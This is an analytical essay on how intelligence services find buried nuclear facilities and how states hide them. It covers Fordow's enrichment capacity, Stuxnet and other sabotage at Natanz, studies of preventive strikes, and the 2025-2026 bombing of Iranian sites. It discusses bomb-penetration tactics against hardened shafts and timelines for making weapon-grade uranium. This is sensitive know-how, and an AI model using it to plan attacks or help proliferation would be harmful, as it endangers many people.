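*Underground Facilities* (Richelson 2012) introduces a collection of American documents on buried sites at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In 2001 the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told Congress that intelligence agencies suspected there were more than 10,000 hard and buried targets around the world and expected the number to grow. Governments use tunnels to shelter leaders, aircraft, missiles, fuel and grain, so most of these targets have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

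That makes false alarms like Kumchang-ri very likely. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tunnels contain nuclear work, and that analysts correctly flag nine of the ten but wrongly flag 1% of the others. They would flag nine real sites and about 100 false ones, so a flagged tunnel would have only about an 8% chance of containing nuclear work. These numbers are invented, and in practice analysts concentrate on a few countries, which improves the odds. Even so, an attacker who wants to avoid bombing an empty tunnel needs some evidence of what is inside.

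According to Richelson, analysts first establish that an underground site exists, then what it is for, and then its layout, staff, equipment and output. For a possible attack, they also need to know the depth, the type of rock and how the builders reinforced the site.

Satellites are most useful for the first step. They can photograph construction and entrances, and analysts can estimate from the spoil how much rock was removed. For the later steps, agencies intercept communications and recruit human sources, including foreign workers who helped build the site. They also try to measure the vibration, sound, magnetic fields and chemical traces that escape through the ground and air. The documents include studies of heat shimmer and one proposal to find deep cavities from orbit by measuring tiny differences in gravity. Many of these documents are research papers, so they are better evidence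 of what the agencies hoped to do than of what they could do.

In 1997 the United States set up the Underground Facility Analysis Center to combine this work. It started with 20 people and had 240 by 2009.

In an early case, Libya began digging an underground plant near Tarhunah, southeast of Tripoli. American satellites spotted it, and in April 1996 the Department of Defense publicly identified it as a future chemical weapons plant. By late June, visible activity outside had reportedly stopped. Exposure alone may have been enough to halt the work, but Libya was at an early stage and had little to lose by giving up the site.

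### Natanz and Fordow

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and kept the program secret for more than 15 years. An exile group revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. It planned to install a total of 48,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The main halls lay more than 50 feet underground, according to a news extract on the website Law in Action.

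Once Natanz was exposed, only its cover of earth and concrete protected it from bombs, and few analysts thought this was enough. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, expected an attack to destroy it. But the plant was under IAEA inspection and Iran said it was for reactor fuel, which made an attack harder to justify.

Iran put its next enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. According to the design it later gave the IAEA, the plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. The site was close to a Revolutionary Guard base that already had air defenses, so Iran, unlike Syria, had some protection without adding missile batteries that might attract attention.

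The IAEA later reported that satellite photographs showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American officials said in September 2009 that they had been watching it for several years. Tunnels on a military site could have been for missiles or storage, so working out what Iran intended to put in them was harder than seeing the construction. The officials said they had several sources but did not explain publicly how they had become certain.

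Iran told the IAEA about the Fordow enrichment plant a few days before President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it on September 25, 2009. Western officials believed Iran had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran maintained that it had declared the plant earlier than its obligations required. Other governments had found Fordow before it enriched any uranium.

### Was Fordow too small?

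Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, calculated Fordow's enrichment capacity from IAEA data on the centrifuges already running at Natanz. They estimated that each centrifuge produced 0.44 separative work units of enrichment a year, far below the published estimates of 1.4 to 3. Three thousand such centrifuges would produce about 1,320 units a year.

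They wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that at this rate Fordow would need close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for an ordinary power reactor, so it made no sense as a commercial plant. It would also need more than 3.4 years to turn natural uranium into enough bomb-grade material for one simple weapon, which they thought too slow for a bomb program. Starting from the low-enriched uranium at Natanz would cut this to about a year, but the inspectors there would almost certainly notice the missing material.

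Albright and Brannan, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, objected that newer centrifuges would do better. American officials had said the plant was the right size for "a bomb or two a year". The table compares the main estimates for 3,000 centrifuges starting from natural uranium, including those in Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential*. Albright and Brannan's times are based on 15 kilograms per bomb, the low end of their range.

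| Estimate | Units per machine per year | Time to make uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Barzashka and Oelrich | 0.44 | more than 3.4 years |
| Iran Watch, at the output then achieved | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Albright and Brannan, low case | 0.6–0.7 | 13 to 15 months |
| Iran Watch, at twice that output | 1.0 | 1.1 years |
| Albright and Brannan, expected case | 1.0–1.5 | 6 to 9 months |

Part of the disagreement is about how much uranium a bomb needs. If it takes 3,200 units of separative work, as Iran Watch assumes, Barzashka and Oelrich's own figure for the centrifuges gives 2.4 years instead of 3.4. Barzashka and Oelrich seem to have the better case on how the centrifuges performed in 2009. In *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (2009), they point out that they used measurements that IAEA inspectors had checked, whereas Albright and Brannan relied on Iranian logbooks that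 overstated production.

The two sides also disagreed about how Iran would use Fordow in a crisis. Barzashka and Oelrich argued that if Iran expected to be caught, speed would matter most, so it would do better to expel the inspectors and use the larger plant at Natanz. Albright and Brannan replied that Natanz would probably not survive long enough, whereas Fordow would withstand an air attack, although its entrances might not. Natanz also had only about 3,900 centrifuges enriching uranium that November, so it was much less of an advantage in speed than its planned size suggests.

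Later evidence suggests that Iran intended Fordow for weapons, despite doubts about how useful the plant would be for that purpose. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker 2019) concludes from the archive that Iran originally designed the plant to make enough uranium for one or two weapons a year. The plant was part of the Amad Plan, an early 2000s program to build five nuclear weapons. Israel had an interest in this conclusion, but the documents are consistent with satellite photographs of early construction.

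The calculation and the archive are compatible if Iran's planners expected better centrifuges. To make one or two bombs a year by Iran Watch's allowance, each machine would have had to produce about 1.1 to 2.1 units, two to five times what Barzashka and Oelrich found at Natanz. Iran could make up for weak machines at Natanz by installing more of them, but Fordow was a small hidden plant whose tunnels limited the number.

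Poor performance would also have made secrecy harder to keep. At the 10% yearly risk of discovery used earlier, taking 3.4 years rather than one year to make a bomb would raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, on top of the risk during construction. A fully secret plant would also have needed its own hidden source of uranium gas, because inspectors were watching the conversion plant at Esfahan.

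Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow made the most sense as one of several such plants, and in November 2009 Iran announced that it would build ten more. An official at Albright's institute compared believing this to believing in the tooth fairy, according to FAS's *The Revelation of Fordow+10*. The official was closer to the truth, since Iran still had only three known enrichment plants in 2022, two of them at Natanz (Albright and Burkhard 2022, *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*).

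Some Iranian sources described Fordow as a backup that would make bombing Natanz pointless. Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out that Israel and the United States feared Natanz because it could make bomb material, so a backup could deter them only if it could make bomb material too. Fordow would therefore have looked like a weapons plant even if its purpose had been purely civilian.

Iran began enriching at Fordow around the start of 2012 and stopped under the 2015 nuclear agreement. It resumed in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement. The plant was no longer secret, so only the space inside the mountain limited its size, and by then better centrifuges were easing that limit. In June 2024 the IAEA reported that Iran was installing nearly 1,400 advanced centrifuges there. Albright projected that they would raise the plant's capacity by 360%, according to *Iran to Significantly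 Increase Nuclear Enrichment Plant’s Breakout Capability* (2024) by FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran.

### Sabotage

Burying the centrifuges did not protect them from sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, interfered with the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, though neither has officially said so. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), which draws on the worm's code and information about the plant, describes two separate forms of attack. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

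The direct damage was modest, since Iran recovered fairly quickly and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm may have delayed Iran further while its engineers looked for faults in their own machines, but nobody outside the program can measure that delay well. The worm also suited the attackers because it caused no explosion and gave Iran no obvious moment to retaliate.

On July 2, 2020, an explosion and fire destroyed the building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage, and most outside observers suspected Israel. The enrichment halls were underground, but this workshop was on the surface, and the plans for new machines at Natanz and Fordow depended on it. The V-2 parts factory at Jenbach had been the same kind of bottleneck, but the Allies had not found it.

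Power supply was another weakness. In April 2021, within hours of Iran announcing that it had started its latest centrifuges, a blackout at Natanz damaged some of the machines, according to the extract at Law in Action. Daimler-Benz had learned at Neckarelz that an underground factory is still vulnerable through its power cables. The risk is greater for centrifuges, because they spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them.

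These attacks also slowed Iran's expansion. Iran had planned to install 1,000 advanced IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021, but Albright and Burkhard found in mid-2022 that the plans were significantly behind schedule. Sabotage was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

Iran responded in 2020 by announcing a new assembly plant inside a mountain near Natanz, able to make several thousand centrifuges a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. In April 2021 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said that crews were working around the clock to move all the sensitive halls at Natanz "into the heart of the mountain". The rock would protect the plant from a bomb or a drone, but it would do little against malicious software or a worker paid by another government.

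## Studies of many nuclear programs, 2005–2024

The experience of Iran, Iraq or Syria alone cannot show how often secrecy or depth protects a program. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several political scientists compared many programs at once or built formal models of the attacker's decision.

### Do preventive attacks delay weapons?

Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, reviewed attacks from the Second World War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found that limited strikes had generally failed to substantially delay the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

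Reiter gives two main reasons. First, several of the states under attack were not close to getting a weapon. The Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor research, but German scientists had made errors that would probably have kept them from a bomb anyway. In 1998 American missiles hit a factory in Sudan on weak evidence that it made chemical weapons, and in 2003 Iraq had no weapons programs left to destroy. Second, governments learned from Osirak to harden, duplicate and hide their facilities. As early as 1993, the US Air Force opposed bombing North Korea's nuclear program because there might be important parts the Air Force did not know about.

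Intelligence agencies have also missed programs or misjudged their progress. During World War II the Allies did not know that Japan had a nuclear program. In July 1949 the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The main weakness of Reiter's review is its small number of very different cases. We can learn little about what bombing an advanced program would achieve from an attack on one that was making little progress. Reiter also wrote a year before Israel destroyed Syria's reactor, and no public evidence shows that Syria ever built another.

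Scholars can disagree about the effect of even a single raid. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment site at Zaafaraniyah. Reiter describes Iraq's program as dormant at the time, but Fuhrmann says in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the raid significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic separation. Both could be right if the missiles destroyed equipment that was still usable but that Iraq had already stopped using.

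### When governments attack

Matthew Fuhrmann's survey counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a campaign against economic targets.

Other governments planned attacks and then held back. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967.

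Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected attacks on nuclear programs and serious plans for attacks from 1941 to 2000, and tested statistically what made them more likely. The risk was higher if the two states had fought each other before, if the state with the nuclear program was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policies. Fuhrmann illustrates the first finding with Israel, which had fought wars against Iraq but no major war against Algeria, and did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants.

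Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 4.8), so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the rerun didn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

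Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. This is difficult to reconcile with some of the cases in Fuhrmann's survey. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because officials expected condemnation, and the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. The data include plans as well as attacks, which may explain the difference. A government that drew up a plan and then dropped it for fear of the consequences would still count as having seriously considered an attack. The study is therefore better evidence of which programs governments consider attacking than of which ones they attack.

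Fuhrmann also argues that an attack is less likely to succeed against a program with more facilities. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site to hit. In Iran, he lists six that an attacker would probably need to destroy, twice as many as Raas and Long had thought necessary in 2006. The argument supports dispersal, but two successful raids on single sites are too few to test it.

### How often hiding works

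Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied how states pursue nuclear weapons rather than why they want them. His *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) set out four strategies, which he developed further in the book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* (MIT News) reports that at least 29 countries have made some effort to become nuclear powers, 19 have tried to build a bomb and 10 have succeeded.

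| Strategy | What the state does | States that got the bomb this way |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Builds as fast as it can, because nobody is able to stop it | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds while a great power protects it or tolerates the work | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | Tries to finish before its enemies find out | South Africa |
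| Hedging | Develops the technology but stops short of a bomb | None, by definition |

According to Switzer's (2024) review of the book *Seeking The Bomb*, ten states tried to build a bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded. That is a success rate of 10%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

South Africa didn't keep its secret perfectly either. It built its weapons in the 1980s and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. But American officials had long suspected a program, and Soviet intelligence had detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test in the 1970s. According to Fuhrmann, Moscow asked Washington for help in attacking one of the main South African plants but did not get it. South Africa therefore succeeded partly because enemies who knew something about the program did not act.

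The other nine programs did not all fail because they were found and bombed. Iraq and Syria were bombed, but Taiwan and South Korea, which Switzer also lists as hiders, stopped under American pressure. Libya's program failed "over and over again" for three decades before the government gave it up in 2003, Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks. Secrecy may have added to Libya's technical failures by cutting its engineers off from help, but weak management would have hurt an open program too.

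Narang predicts a state's strategy by asking a sequence of questions. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it doesn't, he expects it to develop relevant technology and go no further, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*. Later questions concern allies, domestic politics and vulnerability to outside intervention. MIT News reports that the theory gets more than 85% of the historical cases right, but Narang developed it from the same history, so that figure does not show how well it would predict new cases.

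Switzer calls the theory a heuristic rather than a testable statistical model. He objects that it relies on formal defense treaties instead of on whether a state believes its ally will keep its promise. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Narang counts China as a sprinter, although it gave its plants misleading names and both superpowers considered attacking them. If China counted as a successful hider, the hiders' success rate would rise to 2 in 11, or 18%.

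### A model of the attacker's decision

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask why a state would start a weapons program that its enemy is willing to attack. Their answer depends on how well the enemy can see the program. The version below simplifies theirs and uses invented numbers.

Suppose a finished bomb would raise the builder's payoff by 10 and lower its enemy's by 10. Starting a program lowers the builder's payoff by 2. An attack lowers the enemy's payoff by 4 and the builder's by 5, and stops the program if there is one. The enemy detects a real program with probability *s* and never falsely detects one.

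If the attacker sees everything (*s* = 1), it will attack any program, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. The builder knows this and doesn't start one. If the attacker would lose more than 10 by attacking, its threat would not be credible and the builder would go ahead, but there would be no war in that case either.

Now suppose the attacker misses some programs and attacks only when it detects one. The builder's expected gain from starting is

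10(1 − *s*) − 5*s* − 2 = 8 − 15*s*.

This is negative whenever *s* is above about 0.53, so fairly good detection is enough to deter the builder.

Below 0.53, the builder would benefit from starting a program if the attacker waited for evidence. But an attacker that expected the builder to start would attack without evidence. If it always did so, the builder would have no reason to start, and the attacker would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides act unpredictably. The builder starts just often enough to leave a 40% chance of a hidden program when the attacker has seen no evidence. The attacker is then indifferent, because it loses 4 by attacking and an expected 0.4 × 10 = 4 by waiting. It attacks without evidence just often enough to make the builder indifferent about starting.

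| Chance of detecting a program | Builder starts one | Attacker strikes after seeing nothing | Overall chance of an attack | Share of attacks that hit a state with no program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| 0.5 | 57% | 20% | 43% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 64% | 69% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 76% | 77% | 57% |

Better secrecy makes an attack more likely here, because the attacker stops treating a lack of evidence as reassuring. It also lowers the chance that a program, once started, survives to completion, from 40% when *s* is 0.5 to 21% when *s* is 0.1.

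The attacker could instead pay the builder not to start, and stop paying if it caught the builder cheating. The payment must be at least 8/*s* − 15 for the builder to do better by complying than by cheating. With *s* at 0.5, that is only 1, much less than an attack would cost. With *s* at 0.4, it is 5, which is more than an attack would cost. In this example, the threat alone works when detection (*s*) is above 0.53, and a bargain can work down to about 0.42. Below that, the payment needed would cost the attacker more than an attack.

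An enemy deciding whether to attack considers a program's progress as well as its existence. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), model a program that advances over time while its enemy observes it imperfectly. In their model, the enemy has good reason to wait while a bomb seems far off, because the program may fail or the two sides may reach a deal.

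The same invented costs can show how long waiting makes sense. Let *h* be the chance that the builder finishes within the next year, and suppose that, if it does not, there is a 20% chance that the reason to attack will disappear in that time. Attacking now costs 4. Waiting a year, and then attacking if necessary, costs on average

10*h* + 0.8 × 4 × (1 − *h*).

The attacker does better to wait as long as *h* is below about 12%. If it can see that a program needs five more years, it can safely wait for four, and there is a 59% chance that the reason to attack will disappear during that time. If it knows only that the program is equally likely to finish in one, two, three, four or five years, *h* is already 20% and it should attack at once, so a builder that hides its slow progress loses the four years the attacker would have waited.

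Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States attacked a program that no longer existed. They assume that the attacker can stop a program without knowing where it is, which fits an invasion but not an air raid, because pilots need a target. Hiding a site's location can therefore protect it from bombers, but hiding whether a program exists or how advanced it is may provoke an invasion or an early raid on the sites the enemy knows about.

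The model also assumes that both sides know *s*. In practice, a builder may wrongly think its program is well hidden, and an attacker may trust poor intelligence. The real situation could then be safer or more dangerous than the table shows.

### Better sensors and more accurate weapons

The 2017 policy brief by Lieber and Press summarizes a longer article, *The New Era of Counterforce*. They argue that two of the main ways of protecting a nuclear arsenal are becoming less effective, hardening because weapons are more accurate and concealment because sensors are better. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, drones can watch an area for hours, and computers can search far more data than human analysts could.

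Submarine-launched warheads have become much more accurate. If each warhead's result were independent, an attacker in 1985 would have needed well over a dozen to be as effective against a hardened silo as one was in 2017. The attacker would have needed even more if the first explosions interfered with the warheads arriving behind them.

The evidence on sensors is more mixed. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence tracked submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War much better than most scholars believed. But coalition aircraft hunted intensively for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in 1991 without a single confirmed kill. Sensors have improved since then, but launchers in the desert should have been among the easier targets to find.

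Critics also point out that the defender can respond. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that China could keep enough of its nuclear force safe despite American efforts to find and destroy it. A rich state can buy decoys, jammers and more missiles, so Lieber and Press's argument is more convincing for small and poor nuclear powers.

Lieber and Press were writing about finished arsenals. When applied to weapons programs, their argument is stronger for buried plants, whose tunnels are visible to satellites, than for the small hidden plants that worry Kemp. Even an accurate weapon still has to get through rock to reach a buried plant.

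### When to keep a capability hidden

The attacker also has secrets, and they affect whether the builder feels safe. In the model, a builder that believes *s* is 0.6 doesn't start, while one that believes *s* is 0.5 often does. An attacker with good sensors would therefore like the builder to know that they are good. But if the attacker reveals how the sensors work, the builder may find a way around them.

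Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, analyze this problem for military capabilities in general. A capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but revealing it can destroy its usefulness. In the 1960s the United States secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who could respond by making their submarines quieter. The United States needed years to regain some of its ability to track them.

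Green and Long argue that concealment makes most sense for a capability that is hard to replace and easy for an adversary to counter. Their example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so revealing it would have made little sense.

By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. It had other ways of collecting intelligence, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures. The political benefit of proving that the Soviet government had lied was worth the risk.

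A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft could evade radar, but apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft. The account of the deception comes partly from one of its organizers, who had reason to present it as a success.

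Green and Long do not test their rule on a large set of cases, so it is more a guide to making decisions than a finding about how often concealment works. Still, it fits a weapons program quite well. An unfinished bomb has no deterrent value, and an enemy that finds the site early can easily stop the work, so the builder gains little by revealing the program. A finished bomb is much harder to counter and can deter only if others know or suspect that it exists.

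### The programs missing from the data

The findings of these studies depend on which programs scholars know about. South Africa counts as a country that successfully hid its program because its government chose to disclose the program after ending it. If the government had destroyed the records and said nothing, scholars might now count no successes.

Other states may have started small secret programs and dropped them before anyone noticed. If there were five such programs, counting them would lower the success rate for hiding from 1 in 10 to 1 in 15, because none of them produced a bomb. But it would make secrecy look better at preventing discovery, because nobody found them.

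Finished arsenals that nobody knows about are probably much rarer than undiscovered small programs that failed early. A bomb requires years of work and many people, and a state that has one usually wants its enemies to at least suspect it.

Programs that never began are even harder to count. In the model, when detection is above 0.53, the threat of attack deters every program, so no attacks occur. A scholar studying only actual attacks would find none and might conclude that the threat had no effect. For the same reason, Reiter's finding that raids rarely delayed the states they hit does not show how many other states decided against a program because they feared a raid.

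Counting such states requires a judgment about what each would have done if it had felt safe. Monteiro and Debs (2014) come closer to such a count in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* by including states that refrained from acquiring weapons. For each state they code the security threat it faced, its power relative to its adversaries and the protection it got from allies. They argue that weak states without protective allies rarely get the bomb, because a stronger enemy can credibly threaten to attack first. But a weak state may also lack money, engineers or a serious wish for a bomb, and these reasons are hard to separate from fear of attack.

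The effects of diplomacy are also hard to separate from those of fear of attack. Reiter cites a count of 21 states that voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons or ambitions and credits international influence for many of these decisions. Some of these governments may also have feared attack. Libya gave up its program the same year the United States invaded Iraq, and scholars still disagree about how much the invasion mattered.

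Attackers also choose their targets, which biases the record of raids. If they prefer programs with one vulnerable site, as Fuhrmann suggests, past raids make bombing look more effective than it would be against a dispersed program. If they attack only the governments they consider most determined, past raids may make it look less effective, because those governments are also the most likely to rebuild. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

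## The strikes on Iran, June 2025 to late 2026

Iran in 2025 was a much harder target than Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, which each had one main building above ground. Its largest enrichment halls lay under earth and concrete at Natanz and inside a mountain at Fordow, and it had a network of deep tunnels near its conversion plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the program from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The two countries went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. Inspectors had been visiting the main plants for years, so their locations were known, and the attackers' main difficulty was reaching them underground.

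### How deep a bomb can reach

The GBU-57 is the heaviest conventional penetrating bomb in the American arsenal, and only the B-2 bomber can deliver it in combat. It weighs 30,000 pounds, carries a 5,000-pound explosive warhead and can reportedly travel through 60 meters of ground before it explodes, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

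Press accounts usually give the 60-meter figure without specifying the kind of ground. They have applied it to earth, rock and reinforced concrete, but it cannot be right for all three. A penetrator goes deeper if it is heavier for its width or hits faster, and it stops sooner in stronger material. Solid granite resists it much better than soil or soft, cracked rock. The United States has not published how deep the bomb goes in different rocks, but 60 meters is probably too high for granite. If granite cut the bomb's reach to 30 meters (an invented figure), a hall 80 meters down would have 50 meters of rock between it and the explosion instead of 20.

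The attacker can get deeper by dropping a second bomb into the hole left by the first. It can also avoid most of the rock by hitting the shafts and tunnels that every buried plant needs for air and access. An explosion in a shaft can send its blast down into the hall, while one at a tunnel entrance may leave the hall undamaged but cut it off until somebody digs it out. British bombs had defeated the bunker at Wizernes in a similar way, without breaking its dome.

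### Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan

The hall at Fordow was reportedly at least 80 meters deep, deeper than the GBU-57 could reportedly penetrate. On June 22 American bombers dropped 12 of these bombs there, leaving six craters above the ventilation system. CSIS describes the method as "double tapping", in which the second bomb of each pair falls into the first one's crater. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a slightly different account a few days later. He said the Iranians had covered the ventilation shafts with concrete shortly before the attack, and that at each of two shafts the first bomb was meant to break the cover and the next four to go down the hole. In both accounts, the attackers relied on the shafts because they could not expect the bombs to get through the mountain.

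The attackers had to know where Fordow's shafts led. Caine said American specialists had been studying the plant for 15 years, and CSIS thinks the precision of the attack suggests a great deal of inside information, possibly including blueprints. Fordow's location was no longer secret by 2009, but Iran still had reason to keep the plant's layout secret.

On June 13, Israel destroyed a small above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the site's electricity supply. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days later that the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked or badly damaged the roughly 15,000 centrifuges in the underground halls. The 2021 blackout had already exposed this weakness. The IAEA later also saw signs of direct hits on the halls, and American aircraft dropped two GBU-57s there on June 22, so nobody outside Iran can say how much of the damage came from the power failure.

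At Isfahan, Israeli and American weapons wrecked surface buildings, including those where Iran converted uranium and worked it into metal. The United States used Tomahawk cruise missiles to close the entrances to the tunnels. Caine reportedly told senators that the tunnels were too deep for the penetrators to be very effective.

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) lists eight that the 2025 attacks affected: seven holding nuclear material and an unfinished reactor at Khondab, near Arak. Thirteen others were unaffected, including the Bushehr power reactor and several research laboratories. The agency could not say what had happened to the remaining one, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never visited.

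Israel also attacked the people who ran the program. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, cites an Israeli ambassador's figure of at least 14 leading nuclear scientists killed that June, nine of them in the opening strikes. Iran had replaced scientists after earlier assassinations, but training a successor can take years.

### How much damage the strikes did

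President Trump called the result "obliteration". Governments and agencies disagreed widely about how long Iran would take to recover, as these estimates from the first two weeks show.

| Who | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's intelligence service), early assessment | A delay of a few months |
| CIA director | Key facilities destroyed; years to rebuild them |
| Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years |
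| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |
| IAEA director general | Some enrichment possible again within months |

The Defense Intelligence Agency had low confidence in its assessment, which leaked to the press within days of the American attack. The officials who gave the longer estimates served governments that had just ordered the strikes and wanted them to look successful. Outside analysts also disagreed. Albright's institute judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment program, though it warned about leftover uranium and centrifuges. Jeffrey Lewis thought the attackers had missed too much of the material and equipment, and that the strikes, though brilliantly executed, might turn out to be a strategic failure.

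Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Grossi was estimating how soon Iran could run a few hundred centrifuges somewhere, which might have taken months. The CIA director was estimating how long Iran would need to replace everything it had lost at Natanz and Fordow, which might have taken years, so both could be right.

Observations since then fit the longer estimates better, at least for known plants. Rodgers found virtually no activity at the three bombed sites in October 2025, and Iran had not replaced the transformers and generators at Natanz. Iranian officials said the damage had stopped them from enriching, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites bombed in either year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني»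 في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

This doesn't prove the Defense Intelligence Agency wrong, because Iran may have been able to repair the plants sooner and chosen not to. Anything it rebuilt at Natanz or Fordow would have been an easy target for another attack.

### The uranium that survived

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, but 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the rest from operating records. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that, by an IAEA yardstick, the 60% uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. At the time, the agency and Western governments believed most of this uranium was intact.

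Uranium is much easier to protect than the plants that enrich it. An enrichment plant needs a large hall, steady power and thousands of delicate, connected machines in one place. The 60% uranium needs none of these. In the solid form in which it is normally stored, all of it would take up roughly 130 liters, less than a bathtub, although Iran has to keep it in separate small containers to prevent a chain reaction. Trucks could have moved it in a night. On the day Israel attacked, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that the country would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Bombing a tunnel entrance may also only bury the containers intact and make them harder to reach.

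Destroying most of the uranium would not be enough, either. A tenth of it would supply one weapon, so the uranium is a parallel system, like the duplicate sites in Hausken's model. Suppose Iran divided it into ten equal lots and an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each, independently of the others. At least one lot would survive with probability 0.65. Even at 95% per lot, the chance would be 0.40. (If finding one lot led the attacker to the rest, Iran would do much worse.)

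The surviving uranium also makes the loss of the big plants matter less. Most of the work of enrichment comes in the early stages, and for uranium at 60% nearly all of it has already been done. By Barzashka and Oelrich's figures for Fordow, starting from low-enriched uranium would have cut the time needed for a bomb by about two-thirds. Starting from 60% would take far less time still, or far fewer centrifuges. A plant small enough to hide in the way Kemp describes could therefore be enough to finish the enrichment. Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium into metal and build a weapon, and it has lost buildings and scientists needed for both.

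The best evidence on where the uranium went points to Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA reported for the first time where Iran had stored some of its 60% uranium, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026). The site was the tunnel complex whose entrances American missiles had hit. The same report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), describes satellite photographs showing regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. The agency asked to inspect the site, and Iran refused.

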